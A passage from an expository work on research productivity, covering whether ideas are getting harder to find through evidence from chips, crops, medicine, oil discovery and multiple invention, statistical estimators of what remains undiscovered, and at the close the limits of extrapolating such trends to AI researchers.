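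For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort from a category of spending in the national accounts that is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. It measures output as growth in total factor productivity. The effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

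Totals like these can mislead. Suppose an economy has 100 products, each with ten researchers who improve it by 2 percent a year. If the economy expands to 2,000 products with ten researchers each, the number of researchers rises 20-fold and growth stays at 2 percent. Research productivity calculated from the totals would fall by a factor of 20, although every team was as productive as before. Several economists proposed this explanation in the late 1990s, so Bloom and his co-authors turned to narrow technologies, where a growing number of products can't account for the extra researchers.

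| Record | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23 times | Fell by a factor of 41 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18 times | Fell by a factor of 18 |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23 times | Fell by a factor of 52 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 5.3 times | Fell by a factor of 12 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 10.6 times | Fell by a factor of 3.8 |
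| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1.7 times | Rose by about two thirds |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9 times | Fell by a factor of 5 |
| Cancer survival, all publications, 1975–2006 | 3.5 times | Fell by a factor of 1.2 |
| Cancer survival, clinical trials only | 14 times | Fell by a factor of 4.8 |
| Heart disease deaths, clinical trials only, 1968–2011 | 24 times | Fell by a factor of 25 |
| Sales of listed firms, three decades | 3.8 times | Fell by a factor of 9.2 |

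### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Their measure of research effort, based on spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, rose 18-fold over the same period, so they estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

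Deciding which spending to include was difficult because companies such as IBM and Samsung make many products besides semiconductors. Even at Intel, the share of patents that concerned semiconductors fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Weighting every firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents cuts the rise in effort to a factor of 8, and a broader definition raises it to 26. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Effort rose a great deal under every definition, though the size of the rise is uncertain by a factor of about three.

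For crops, output is the growth in yield per acre over the following five years, after smoothing out the effects of weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The results depend heavily on whether research on pesticides and herbicides counts as effort, and for cotton that choice reverses the trend. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report that figures on how private seed research divided between crops exist for only eight years between 1960 and 2001. They interpolated the missing years. For private research on crop protection, they had no direct figures by crop, so they averaged three related measures.

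For medicine, Bloom and his co-authors measure output in years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because American life expectancy at birth has risen along a straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years a decade. To calculate the years saved by progress against a disease, they multiply the share of deaths it causes by the years of life lost per death and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, ten years are lost per death, and the death rate falls by 4 percent, then 1,000 people gain 100 years in total. They found that the gain for cancer peaked close to that level around 1990 and had fallen to about 60 years by the 2000s.

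"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research effort by counting either all publications on a disease or only those that report clinical trials. This measure is weak because researchers may publish more papers about the same amount of work. Still, the counts show an early rise in research productivity that the other records do not. For cancer, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than eight years of life saved per trial for every 100,000 people to just over one in 2006. If researchers had been using up a fixed pool of ideas from easiest to hardest, productivity would not have risen first. The supply of good treatments, or the ability to find them, must have grown for a while.

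Research productivity in drug development did not decline steadily either. Measured by the number of new drugs that American regulators approved, it fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then roughly doubled to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. A count of approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, and only two or three of each year's new drugs succeed commercially.

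To see how representative these cases were, the team examined listed companies, using sales growth as one measure of output. Research productivity rose in only 12 percent of the 469 firms they could follow across three decades. They had excluded decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but the decline in research productivity remained large when they kept those firms and set a minimum value for their growth.

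Sales growth is an imperfect measure of research productivity because firms compete for some of the same customers. If every carmaker doubles its research, they cannot all take customers from one another, so each firm's research could be as good as ever and still bring it less growth. The firm data are therefore weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find than the amount of data suggests.

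### Why the decline does not settle *r*

When output grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls at the same rate as the number of researchers rises. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 7 percent a year in two fields, while output grows by 35 percent a year in the first and 1.5 percent in the second. Research productivity falls by 7 percent a year in both, but *r*, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort, is 5 in the first field and about 0.2 in the second.

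The working paper shows the difference by estimating *β*, the exponent for depletion in the idea production function. When *λ* is set to 1, *β* is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which output grows, and *r* is 1/*β*.

| Record | Yearly fall in research productivity | *β* | *r* if *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.3 percent | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 6.8 percent | 0.2 | 5 |
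| Corn, seed research only | 9.9 percent | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 3.4 percent | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Firms' sales, three decades | 11.1 percent | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms' employment, three decades | 14.5 percent | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet chips have by far the highest *r*, which is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 4.2 doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, or five times for each doubling of effort. In the economy, effort doubled about 4.5 times between the 1930s and the 2000s. At the average growth rate of 1.5 percent a year, productivity roughly tripled, which is 1.6 doublings. This gives an *r* of 0.35, slightly above the table's figure because growth slowed during the period.

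Bloom and his co-authors think chip research expanded so quickly because chips are useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify hiring many more researchers, even as each produced a smaller percentage gain. The steep fall in research productivity therefore partly reflects how successful chips have been.

The choice of wage series affects the estimate for the economy but hardly affects the one for chips. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the pay of an equally able researcher rose faster than the series shows. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues added 1 percent a year to wage growth. This gave a *β* of 2.5 for the economy and 0.2 for chips, so *r* was 0.4 and 5. Dividing spending by GDP per person instead gave a *β* of 2.6 and 0.2. All these estimates put *r* for the whole economy well below 1, the threshold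 for the simple reinvestment loop, and *r* for chip density well above it.

Setting *λ* at 1 hardly affects *r*, because when growth is steady, the record determines only the ratio of the two exponents. The choice of output measure affects *r* more. When the team measured the semiconductor industry's productivity instead of the number of transistors, *β* rose to 0.3 and *r* fell to about 3. If a forecast depended on the square root of the number of transistors, *r* would be half its value for the number itself.

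A high *r* for chips also doesn't show that chip design was ever close to an explosion. People did the research, and the number of researchers depended on budgets rather than on the speed of the chips they designed.

### Knowledge that wears out

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) accept in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that growth per researcher has fallen, but deny that this shows researchers have become less productive. They object that the calculation treats the effect of research as immediate and permanent. In farming, a new crop variety can take decades to develop and spread, and it loses value as pests adapt or better varieties replace it.

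Suppose useful knowledge loses 10 percent of its value each year, and a research service adds ten units a year. The stock of knowledge will settle at 100 units, where annual losses equal additions. From then on, research only replaces what is lost, so productivity is constant and growth per researcher is zero, even though each researcher adds as much knowledge as before. If spending grows at a constant rate instead, the stock of knowledge eventually grows at the same rate, and productivity grows with it.

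This argument changes the explanation more than it changes *r*. In Alston and Pardey's model, productivity equals the stock of knowledge raised to a fixed power. When research grows steadily, the stock grows at the same rate, so that power equals the *r* that the idea production function would give for a long, steady record.

If research stops growing, productivity growth slows but never ends under the idea production function. Under the model in which knowledge wears out, growth stops, and a cut in research makes productivity fall. If *r* is below 1, a system that puts its gains back into research keeps improving ever more slowly under the first model. Under the second, it reaches a ceiling where all its effort goes into replacing the knowledge it loses.

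Another objection is that research takes time to affect productivity. The models agricultural economists most commonly use spread the effects of one year's research over 35 or 50 years. Wang and colleagues, whom Alston and Pardey cite, fitted several patterns of delay to American farm data. Alston and Pardey reject the version with immediate and permanent effects because it implied that more knowledge lowered farm productivity. However, a delay alone can't explain a fall of this size if effort grows steadily.

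Alston and Pardey also say that Bloom and his co-authors used a stock of research capital where they needed yearly spending. This criticism looks mistaken, since Bloom and his co-authors used gross investment from the national accounts, which is a yearly flow. In Alston and Pardey's own series, built from annual research spending, growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, so the choice of series makes almost no difference to the national figure.

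### New wheat, same old yields

Their evidence from wheat breeding is more damaging. American farmers grew 33 named varieties of wheat in 1919 and 186 in 2019. They adopted about four new varieties a year in the first decade, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has fluctuated around 200 since 1970 without much trend, so the number of new varieties per scientist has risen. Since the early 1990s, applications for legal protection of new varieties have also risen relative to the stock of past research.

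Yields, however, grew only linearly, so their percentage growth slowed. If 70 new varieties raise yields no more than 20 once did, each adds less, which is what random search in a pool with a thin tail would produce. But many new varieties suit particular local conditions or replace ones that a disease has overcome. Their value would then lie in losses that farmers avoided, which a plot of yields doesn't show.

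Breeders could separate these explanations by growing old and new varieties side by side in today's fields. If the old varieties now yield much less than they did when they were new, breeders have had to keep up with changing pests and climate. If the old varieties yield as much as ever and the new ones are only slightly better, the gains have become smaller.

The two teams also disagree about how much effort went into wheat. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research on wheat seed rose about sixfold between 1969 and 2009, and that research productivity fell by a factor of nearly 12. Alston and Pardey estimate that the number of scientists stayed flat, while spending, adjusted for research costs, rose from under $100 million a year in the early 1970s to a peak of $189 million in 2012. If effort was constant, research productivity fell only as much as yield growth did, by a factor of about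 two. Most of the apparent decline in wheat research productivity therefore depends on which measure of effort is right.

They also cite a review of 492 studies, in which the financial return to agricultural research appears as high as ever. But the return can stay high while each percentage point of improvement takes more work, because a 1 percent improvement is worth twice as much in an industry twice as large. The review therefore doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as before.

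### Ideas or growth?

Fort and co-authors argued in 2025 that growth has become harder to find but ideas have not. They divide research productivity into two steps, in which researchers produce ideas and firms then turn them into output. Growth per researcher can fall because either step has weakened, and identifying which one requires a separate count of ideas.

Counting ideas requires a unit that keeps its meaning over time. Wheat varieties and patents are candidates, but breeders can release varieties that differ less from one another, and patent offices can change what they accept. A rise in patents per researcher would be good evidence that ideas are no harder to find only if the patents were as valuable as before. If they were, but growth per patent had still fallen, the cause might be that ideas were spreading more slowly between firms or that new products had become harder to sell.

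Anyone estimating the density of easy improvements needs to know which step has weakened, because an economy whose firms ignore good inventions can grow slowly while plenty remains to be invented. The distinction may not matter for an economic forecast, as long as the cause persists.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Wheat yields grew steadily for a century when measured in bushels per acre. But research effort on most crops rose many times over, so even a constant annual gain in bushels would mean a smaller gain per researcher for those crops. Changing the unit therefore makes the decline in returns to research smaller, but removes it only where effort hardly rose.

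### Separating depletion from its rivals

Growth per researcher can fall for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues for checking these reasons before drawing conclusions about that supply. If easy improvements are being depleted, even the best researchers should achieve smaller gains than their predecessors did with the same training and resources. Reducing the number of researchers should not restore the old gains, because the easy improvements would still be gone.

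The economist Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009 that researchers must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. He found that inventors were getting older by the time they first patented and were working in larger teams. This "burden of knowledge" should be lightest in young fields, where there is little to learn. It should also add years of training at the start of researchers' careers and require more specialists on each project. Unlike the depletion of easy ideas, though, it should not make a fully trained team of a given size less productive.

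The burden of knowledge can explain only part of the decline. If people start original work at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65, they lose an eighth of their working lives. If team sizes also doubled, the two changes together would cut output per career by a little more than half, but research productivity in the economy fell by a factor of 41. Most of the training also happens before people join a research payroll, so it barely affects a measure based on research budgets, except through higher pay.

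Duplicated work is easier to detect. Two laboratories sometimes make the same discovery, and the online appendix cites research by Akcigit and Liu which suggests that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. If duplication were the main problem, output per researcher would recover soon after a field shrank and fall immediately after a sudden expansion. With *λ* at 0.75, a 23-fold rise in researchers amounts to only a tenfold rise in useful effort, but research productivity across the economy still falls by a factor of 19. With *λ* at 0.5, it falls by a factor of between eight and nine. Duplication could account for nearly all of the decline only if the extra researchers had contributed almost nothing.

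Yudkowsky takes a view close to that extreme, holding that science scales very poorly with the number of researchers. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote, and won. The game is poor evidence because Kasparov later admitted that he had been reading the message board where his opponents discussed their plans. Voting on each move is also an unusually bad way to combine effort, whereas researchers can work on different problems and use each other's results.

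If expansion brings in weaker researchers, average output per researcher falls even though the best produce as much as before. Adjusting for wages already removes this effect to the extent that pay reflects ability. Assuming faster wage growth, to allow for a gradual fall in graduates' ability, reduced the estimated yearly decline in research productivity for chips from 6.8 to 5.8 percent. For weaker researchers to explain the rest, ability at a given salary would have had to fall by more than 90 percent over 43 years. A more direct check would follow the top 100 researchers in each generation, because the depletion of easy improvements should slow their work too.

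Institutions could also explain the decline, for example if researchers spend more time on grant applications or funders avoid risky projects. One test is to compare laboratories that work on the same problem under different rules, since they face the same supply of ideas. If laboratories slow down in one country but not in another, a shortage of ideas is a poor explanation. The existing cases already make it hard to blame a single institution. Chip research takes place mostly in companies, crop research in both companies and public agencies, and drug research under strict regulation, yet all three show large measured declines in research productivity.

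Companies may also do more defensive research, which protects their market position without improving anything. Bloom and his co-authors mention this possibility in their conclusion. Such research would be most common among established firms with valuable positions to protect, and it would raise their profits but not productivity. This explanation fits the record of listed firms better than that of chips, where engineers did keep doubling the number of transistors.

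### Comparing researchers at one date

Many of these explanations are hard to separate in a time series because knowledge, budgets and the number of researchers all rose together. Comparing individual researchers in the same year avoids the problem of growing knowledge. Suppose two equally able biologists study the same kind of protein, and the one with twice the budget makes 41 percent more discoveries. Both start from the same published knowledge, so depletion cannot explain the gap. In this example, output rises as the square root of a researcher's own resources.

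A comparison of this kind estimates the marginal return, which is what an extra hour or dollar adds. Research productivity is an average over all researchers, and the two can differ greatly. If a laboratory makes 10 discoveries with ten staff and would make 10.2 with an eleventh, its current average is one discovery per person, but the eleventh person would add only 0.2. A funder deciding whether to expand the laboratory needs to know the marginal return.

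The main danger in estimating returns to research funding is that funders give larger budgets to better researchers, so money looks more productive than it is. Following the same researchers as their budgets change for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a university-wide cut, would reduce this error.

Even an accurate estimate for individuals can be wrong for a whole field. If the better-funded biologist often publishes a result one month before the other would have found it, the extra money adds little to what biologists know, and the individual estimate overstates *λ* for the field. A single comparison also can't measure *β*, because everyone in it faces the same depletion. Researchers could estimate the change in difficulty by repeating the study 20 years later on people matched for ability, training and resources. If every level of funding produced fewer discoveries of the same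 value, and the amount of duplication hadn't changed, depletion would be the most likely explanation.

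## Estimating how much is left to find

Falling research productivity shows that discoveries are taking more effort, but the field may have ten good ideas left or ten million. Extending its returns curve doesn't show which, because both cases can fit the same curve over a long stretch. Statisticians and geologists have methods that use more of the record than the running total of discoveries. Some are based on how often searchers find the same thing twice, and others on which sizes of discovery have stopped appearing.

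### Kinds seen only once

Suppose the engine shop's customers send in 1,000 fault reports, and 300 of them describe a fault that appears in no other report. The chance that the next report describes a new fault is then about 30 percent. We can estimate this by treating a randomly chosen report as the latest one. Its fault is new only if none of the other 999 reports describe it, which is true of 300 of the 1,000 reports.

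The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of observations. It comes from work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) notes that the method requires no assumption about how common each kind is, and that biologists use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's expected squared error in the worst case is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points.

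In the yeast experiment described earlier, 53 of the 74 competing mutations were in genes that had mutated more than once. If we treat each of the other 21 as the only mutation in its gene, the next such mutation has about a 28 percent chance of falling in a new gene, give or take up to nine percentage points.

The shop can't work out how many faults remain from a 30 percent chance of a new one. There could be 300 unreported faults that each appear in one report in 1,000, or 30,000 that each appear in one in 100,000. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes two estimators that also use the faults reported more than once. Suppose 300 faults appear once, 150 twice, 80 three times and 40 four times. The Chao estimator divides the square of the first count by twice the second, which gives 300 unreported faults. This is a minimum, since any number of extremely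 rare faults could exist without affecting the counts.

The Good–Toulmin estimator forecasts how many new faults the next 1,000 reports will contain. It alternately adds and subtracts the counts, so the forecast is 300 − 150 + 80 − 40, or 190. This extends the returns curve a short way without assuming a shape for it. But the method fails for longer forecasts. For the next 3,000 reports, it multiplies the four counts by 3, 9, 27 and 81 before adding and subtracting them, which gives an impossible forecast of −1,530 new faults.

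The Good–Turing estimate is also least reliable when a search is nearly finished. If the true chance of a new find is 0.1 percent, an error of half a percentage point is five times the true value. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can bring this proportional error down to zero for every possible distribution, however many observations it uses. A new fault may also be trivial, so estimating the density of easy improvements requires estimating the value of new finds as well.

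### Two searches of the same ground

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose one inspector finds 40 faults in an engine design, and a second, who hasn't seen the first one's list, finds 30, including 12 that the first also found. The second inspector found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 percent. If she also found 30 percent of all the faults, there are 100 in total. Together they have found 58, so 42 remain.

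The method assumes that the faults one inspector found were no easier than the rest for the other to find. In practice, some faults are easier for everyone. If a design has 60 obvious faults that each inspector spots half the time, and 200 subtle ones that each spots 5 percent of the time, each inspector will find about 40 faults, and 15 or 16 of them will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 103, when the true number is 260. Nearly all the missing faults are subtle ones.

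### Oil fields, largest first

Oil companies rarely discover a field twice, but they do tend to find large fields before small ones, because a large field is a bigger target. In 1958 J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts turned this into a method of forecasting. USGS's *Future Supply of Oil and Gas from the Permian Basin* (1980), a report led by the US Geological Survey, applied a modified version to one of the main oil regions of Texas and New Mexico. For fields of a given size, the equation is

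*F*(*w*) = *F*(∞) (1 − *e*^(−*CAw*/*B*)).

*F*(*w*) is the number of fields found after *w* exploratory wells, and *F*(∞) is the number that exist. *A* is the area of a typical field of that size and *B* is the area of the basin, so *A*/*B* is the chance that a well drilled at random hits a particular field. *C* measures how much better the drillers do than they would by drilling at random.

The report's example covers fields that hold the equivalent of about 1.5 to 3 million barrels of oil, at depths down to 5,000 feet. Their average area was 2.2 square miles, in a basin of 100,000 square miles. By the end of 1960, companies had drilled 14,243 wells to these depths and found 59 such fields. With *C* at 2, the wells should have found 47 percent of the total, which implies about 127 fields in all. By the end of 1974, the number of wells had reached 25,055. The equation forecasts 25.5 more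 discoveries from 1961 through 1974, and companies found 25.

This success is less impressive than it looks, because USGS chose *C* to make the total oil forecast for 1961 to 1974 match what companies found. The table shows what the same 59 fields imply with other values of *C*.

| Efficiency *C* | Fields in all | Left to find after 1960 | Forecast for 1961–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 160 | 34 |
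| 2 | 127 | 68 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 97 | 38 | 19 |

The forecast for the next 10,800 wells varies by less than a factor of two, while the estimated number of fields left varies by a factor of four. An accurate short-term forecast is therefore weak evidence that the estimated total is right.

For all sizes at this depth, the model predicted that 1,287 fields would be found by 1974, and 1,387 were. Most of the shortfall was in small fields, which companies had begun to find faster than before. The model also implied that about 34,000 fields remained in the whole basin, compared with 4,036 already found. But most of the oil in fields had already been discovered. Of the remaining fields, 98 percent were smaller than those in the example, and the report projected that another 30,000 exploratory wells would find only about a tenth as much oil and gas as the first 30,000.

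Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues (1980), in *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions*, improved the method and tested it on the Denver basin. They measured effort by the area that the wells had ruled out instead of the number of wells, since a well drilled close to an old one rules out little new ground. They also estimated the efficiency of the search separately for each size of field. If *A* is now the area ruled out and *B* the area where drillers are willing to work, the share of fields found is

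1 − (1 − *A*/*B*)^*c*.

When *c* is 1, the search is random, and searching a tenth of the area finds a tenth of the fields. When *c* is 2.5, the first tenth searched contains 23 percent of the fields and the last tenth contains 0.3 percent. In the Denver basin, *c* was between about two and four for large fields, but small fields were found almost at random.

By the end of 1957, for example, drillers had found 34 fields of 2 to 4 million barrels and had ruled out 39 percent of the area. With *c* at 2.58, ruling out that much area means finding 72 percent of such fields, which gives a total of 47. Using only the record up to 1955, Drew and colleagues forecast the discoveries from 1956 to 1974 and came close in most size classes. Like the hindcasts of manufacturing costs, this test used the actual amount of later effort, in this case the number of wells.

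Drew and colleagues also estimated the search area from where companies had drilled, so their forecast covered only ground that drillers already considered worth searching. That area was roughly 10,000 square miles. In 1969 the Union Pacific Railroad opened 4,400 square miles of almost unexplored land in the basin, and the researchers thought this might have made their forecast slightly too low.

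### What shale did to the estimates

The Permian Basin later produced a much larger surprise of this kind. A separate appraisal by geologists in the 1980 report suggested that companies had already found almost 95 percent of the basin's oil. It put the undiscovered oil at 6.35 billion barrels, including oil that nobody could extract. New fields would yield at most 1.3 billion barrels at the highest price considered. The team also considered shale and other unconventional sources, but expected no supply from them in the foreseeable future.

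USGS's *Assessment of undiscovered continuous oil and gas resources in the Wolfcamp Shale* (2018) estimated that two rock formations in one part of the basin held 46.3 billion barrels of undiscovered oil that companies could extract with existing technology. Two years earlier, *Assessment of Undiscovered Petroleum Resources in the Wolfcamp Shale* estimated that another part held 24 billion barrels. By the end of 1974, companies had found a total of 24 billion recoverable barrels in the whole basin.

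The later figure, 46.3, ignores cost, so comparing it with 1.3 would exaggerate the error. But 46.3 is also seven times the 1980 estimate of all undiscovered oil in the ground, recoverable or not. The earlier forecasters may have been right about conventional fields, but the record of finds contained no sign of shale oil. Shale oil is spread through a whole layer of rock, so it doesn't form the separate targets counted in their equation, and companies could extract it on a large scale only after learning to drill sideways and fracture the rock.

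Heavy spending also doesn't show that large finds remain. According to another USGS report, companies keep drilling exploratory wells as long as they find fields big enough to be profitable, even when the total they discover is small.

### Asteroids, mammals and elements

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, looked for the same tendency in science. He assumed that large asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones, and light chemical elements easier than heavy ones. He fitted an exponential decline to the average size of each year's discoveries, using the inverse of atomic weight as the measure of size for elements.

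| Discoveries | Measure of ease | Halves about every | Variation explained (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 1802–2008 | Diameter | 28 years | 0.93 |
| Mammals, 1760–2003 | Body weight | 27 years | 0.31 |
| Elements, 1669–2006 | 1/atomic weight | 93 years | 0.35 |

The fit is good only for asteroids. The rates also depend on how size is measured. Weight varies roughly as the cube of length, so the length of newly discovered mammals would take about 80 years to halve. Arbesman also fitted the decline to calendar time instead of effort.

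Discoveries got smaller, but their number did not fall. Zoologists described about 250 new mammal species per decade throughout the period, and the number of known asteroids grew almost exponentially. Arbesman explains this by treating the rate of discovery as ease multiplied by scientific effort, which was rising. His series are therefore good evidence that the large asteroids ran out first, but they don't show how many small ones are left. To estimate that, he would need to know how many asteroids of each size exist, or how thoroughly astronomers had searched for them.

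*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) treats machine-aided discovery as collecting a complete set of coupons. If there are 100 kinds and each draw is equally likely to produce any of them, the first 50 kinds take about 69 draws on average and the last 50 take about 450. This is the simplest form of depletion, and it assumes that the set of coupons is fixed. Asteroids come close to being a fixed set, although better telescopes keep bringing fainter ones within reach, but it is much less clear that ideas do.

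### Ideas that people find twice

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other. Frequent coincidences of this kind would mean that many people are working through a small set of available ideas, while rare ones would suggest that the set is large. Independent discoveries are therefore the closest equivalent, in the history of ideas, to the recaptured fish that biologists use to estimate the size of a population.

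In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently, summarized in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they had searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Later lists by Robert Merton and Dean Simonton had 264 and 1,434 cases. All these lists leave out ideas that only one person had, so they can't show how common multiple discovery is. The Good–Turing estimate depends on those single discoveries, so applying it to these lists would put the chance of a new idea at zero.

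Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count the single discoveries too. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current result, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. Hill and Stein found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 percent of proteins in the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit protein structures before publishing them. Among 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 5.6 percent appeared in more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers had the same authors. Only 0.02 percent of American patents were involved in formal disputes over who invented first.

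The protein figure shows what these rates would imply if the usual assumptions held. Suppose that out of 1,000 proteins, 971 had one team each and 29 had two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next project is on a new protein is 971/1,029, or 94 percent. The Chao estimator gives at least 16,000 proteins still to find, or 16 for each one found.

Clancy instead uses the rates to estimate how long the world would wait for an idea if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea in any year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. He points out that this calculation treats all ideas alike, whereas important ones seem to have independent discoverers much more often. If so, a search may have found most of the large ideas within reach and few of the small ones, as in the Permian Basin.

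Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, also found large differences in how many people discover each idea. If every idea were equally easy to find and people searched independently, the number of discoverers per idea would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. They examined Merton's and Simonton's lists, the protein data and a set of influential papers, and large groups were much more common than that in all four. They conclude that discoveries are not independent. But independent searchers would also produce this pattern if some ideas were far easier to find or more attractive than others, so the distribution alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

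### Where the assumptions fail for ideas

These methods need a fixed population, a stable way of searching, independent searchers, and a rule for deciding when two finds are the same. The search for ideas meets none of these conditions, which biases the estimates upward in some ways and downward in others.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the record | Estimate of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries open up new ideas | The record predates the additions | Too low |
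| A new method reaches what was out of reach | The record contains no trace of the new supply | Too low |
| The method improves during the record | Finds hold up despite depletion | Too high |
| Searchers share training and fashions | Too many matches | Too low |
| Publication discourages repetition | Too few matches | Too high |
| Separated groups pursue different subjects | Too few matches | Too high |
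| The rule for a match is too loose | Too many matches | Too low |
| The rule for a match is too strict | Too few matches | Too high |

Replenishment and new methods make the estimates too low for the same reason shale did. An estimate covers only what searchers could reach at the time. If it is otherwise sound, a forecaster who expects search tools to improve should treat it as a minimum.

The effect of publication can be just as large. If the two inspectors were laboratories that read each other's papers, the second might hear about nine of the 12 shared discoveries in time and drop them. It would then make 21 discoveries instead of 30, with only three in common, and the formula would give 40 × 21/3, or 280, instead of 100. Scientists and inventors have strong reasons to avoid repeating published work, so estimates based on the low rates in Clancy's review probably overstate how many ideas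 remain untouched. The Protein Data Bank reduces this error because it records work before publication, but it still omits the teams that gave up.

Separating the searchers would prevent this, and researchers have been separated on a large scale twice. During the First World War, citations of papers from enemy countries fell by 85 percent relative to their earlier share. Soviet and American mathematicians were partly isolated from each other for much longer. In both cases, the two sides drifted towards different subjects. Their work would therefore overlap less than two random searches of the same ideas, and capture–recapture would overestimate the total.

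Deciding what counts as a match is harder for ideas than for fish. According to INSEAD Knowledge, social scientists argued for decades over when two ideas are the same, since two people may reach one concept by different routes and describe it in different words. Li and colleagues count influential papers as one discovery if they displace the same earlier paper. This rule reasonably matches Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's work of the 1930s, but it could also match two papers that displace the same predecessor with quite different ideas. A patent dispute requires much closer agreement. Such differences in definition probably explain part of the more than 250-fold gap between the rates for patents and for technical terms.

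Because there are errors in both directions, nobody can safely use the published rates of coincidence to estimate how many ideas remain. A company could get a better estimate for a narrow problem by giving it to two teams for a few weeks, keeping their notes separate, and having outsiders match the two lists under a rule written in advance. The list of possible ideas would hardly change in that time, and neither team could drop an idea because the other had it. Shared training and obvious ideas would still increase the overlap, so a large overlap might not mean that few ideas remain. A small overlap would be fairly strong evidence that many remain, provided that both teams had worked on the same parts of the problem.

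## Carrying a curve from one kind of searcher to another

A returns curve describes what one kind of searcher has found, and an estimate of what remains describes what that searcher could still find. People who forecast AI want to apply both to a different searcher, a machine that does the research people do now. Suppose the engine shop has cut fuel use by 2 percent a month for years, and its owner then buys a simulator that tests a nozzle in one second instead of five hours. She can't use the old monthly figure to predict next month's saving, because it depended on mechanics who needed five hours per test.

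A regularity can break when the process behind it changes. This is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made about government policy in 1976 and Yudkowsky applied to AI forecasting. American unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relation called the Phillips curve. But that pattern came from a period when the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. To predict the effect of a change, an analyst needs a model of what the change leaves the same. Economists call such a model microfoundations.

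### Eighteen months of whose time?

In 2001 Yudkowsky asked Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extending technological trends, whether a trend set by human engineers could continue unchanged once far more powerful minds existed. Kurzweil had drawn Moore's law as a single line through the dates when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, a thousand brains and a billion brains. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that the more powerful minds would themselves keep the trend going. He also suggested, on the spot, that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the minds' ability to improve them.

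One naive extrapolation is that computing speed doubles every 18 months of calendar time, whoever does the research. An equally naive one is that it doubles every 18 months of the researchers' own time. If the researchers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes 18 months and lets them think twice as fast. The next takes nine months, then four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. If the researchers speed up continuously instead of at each doubling, speed becomes infinite after 26 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits a version of this argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

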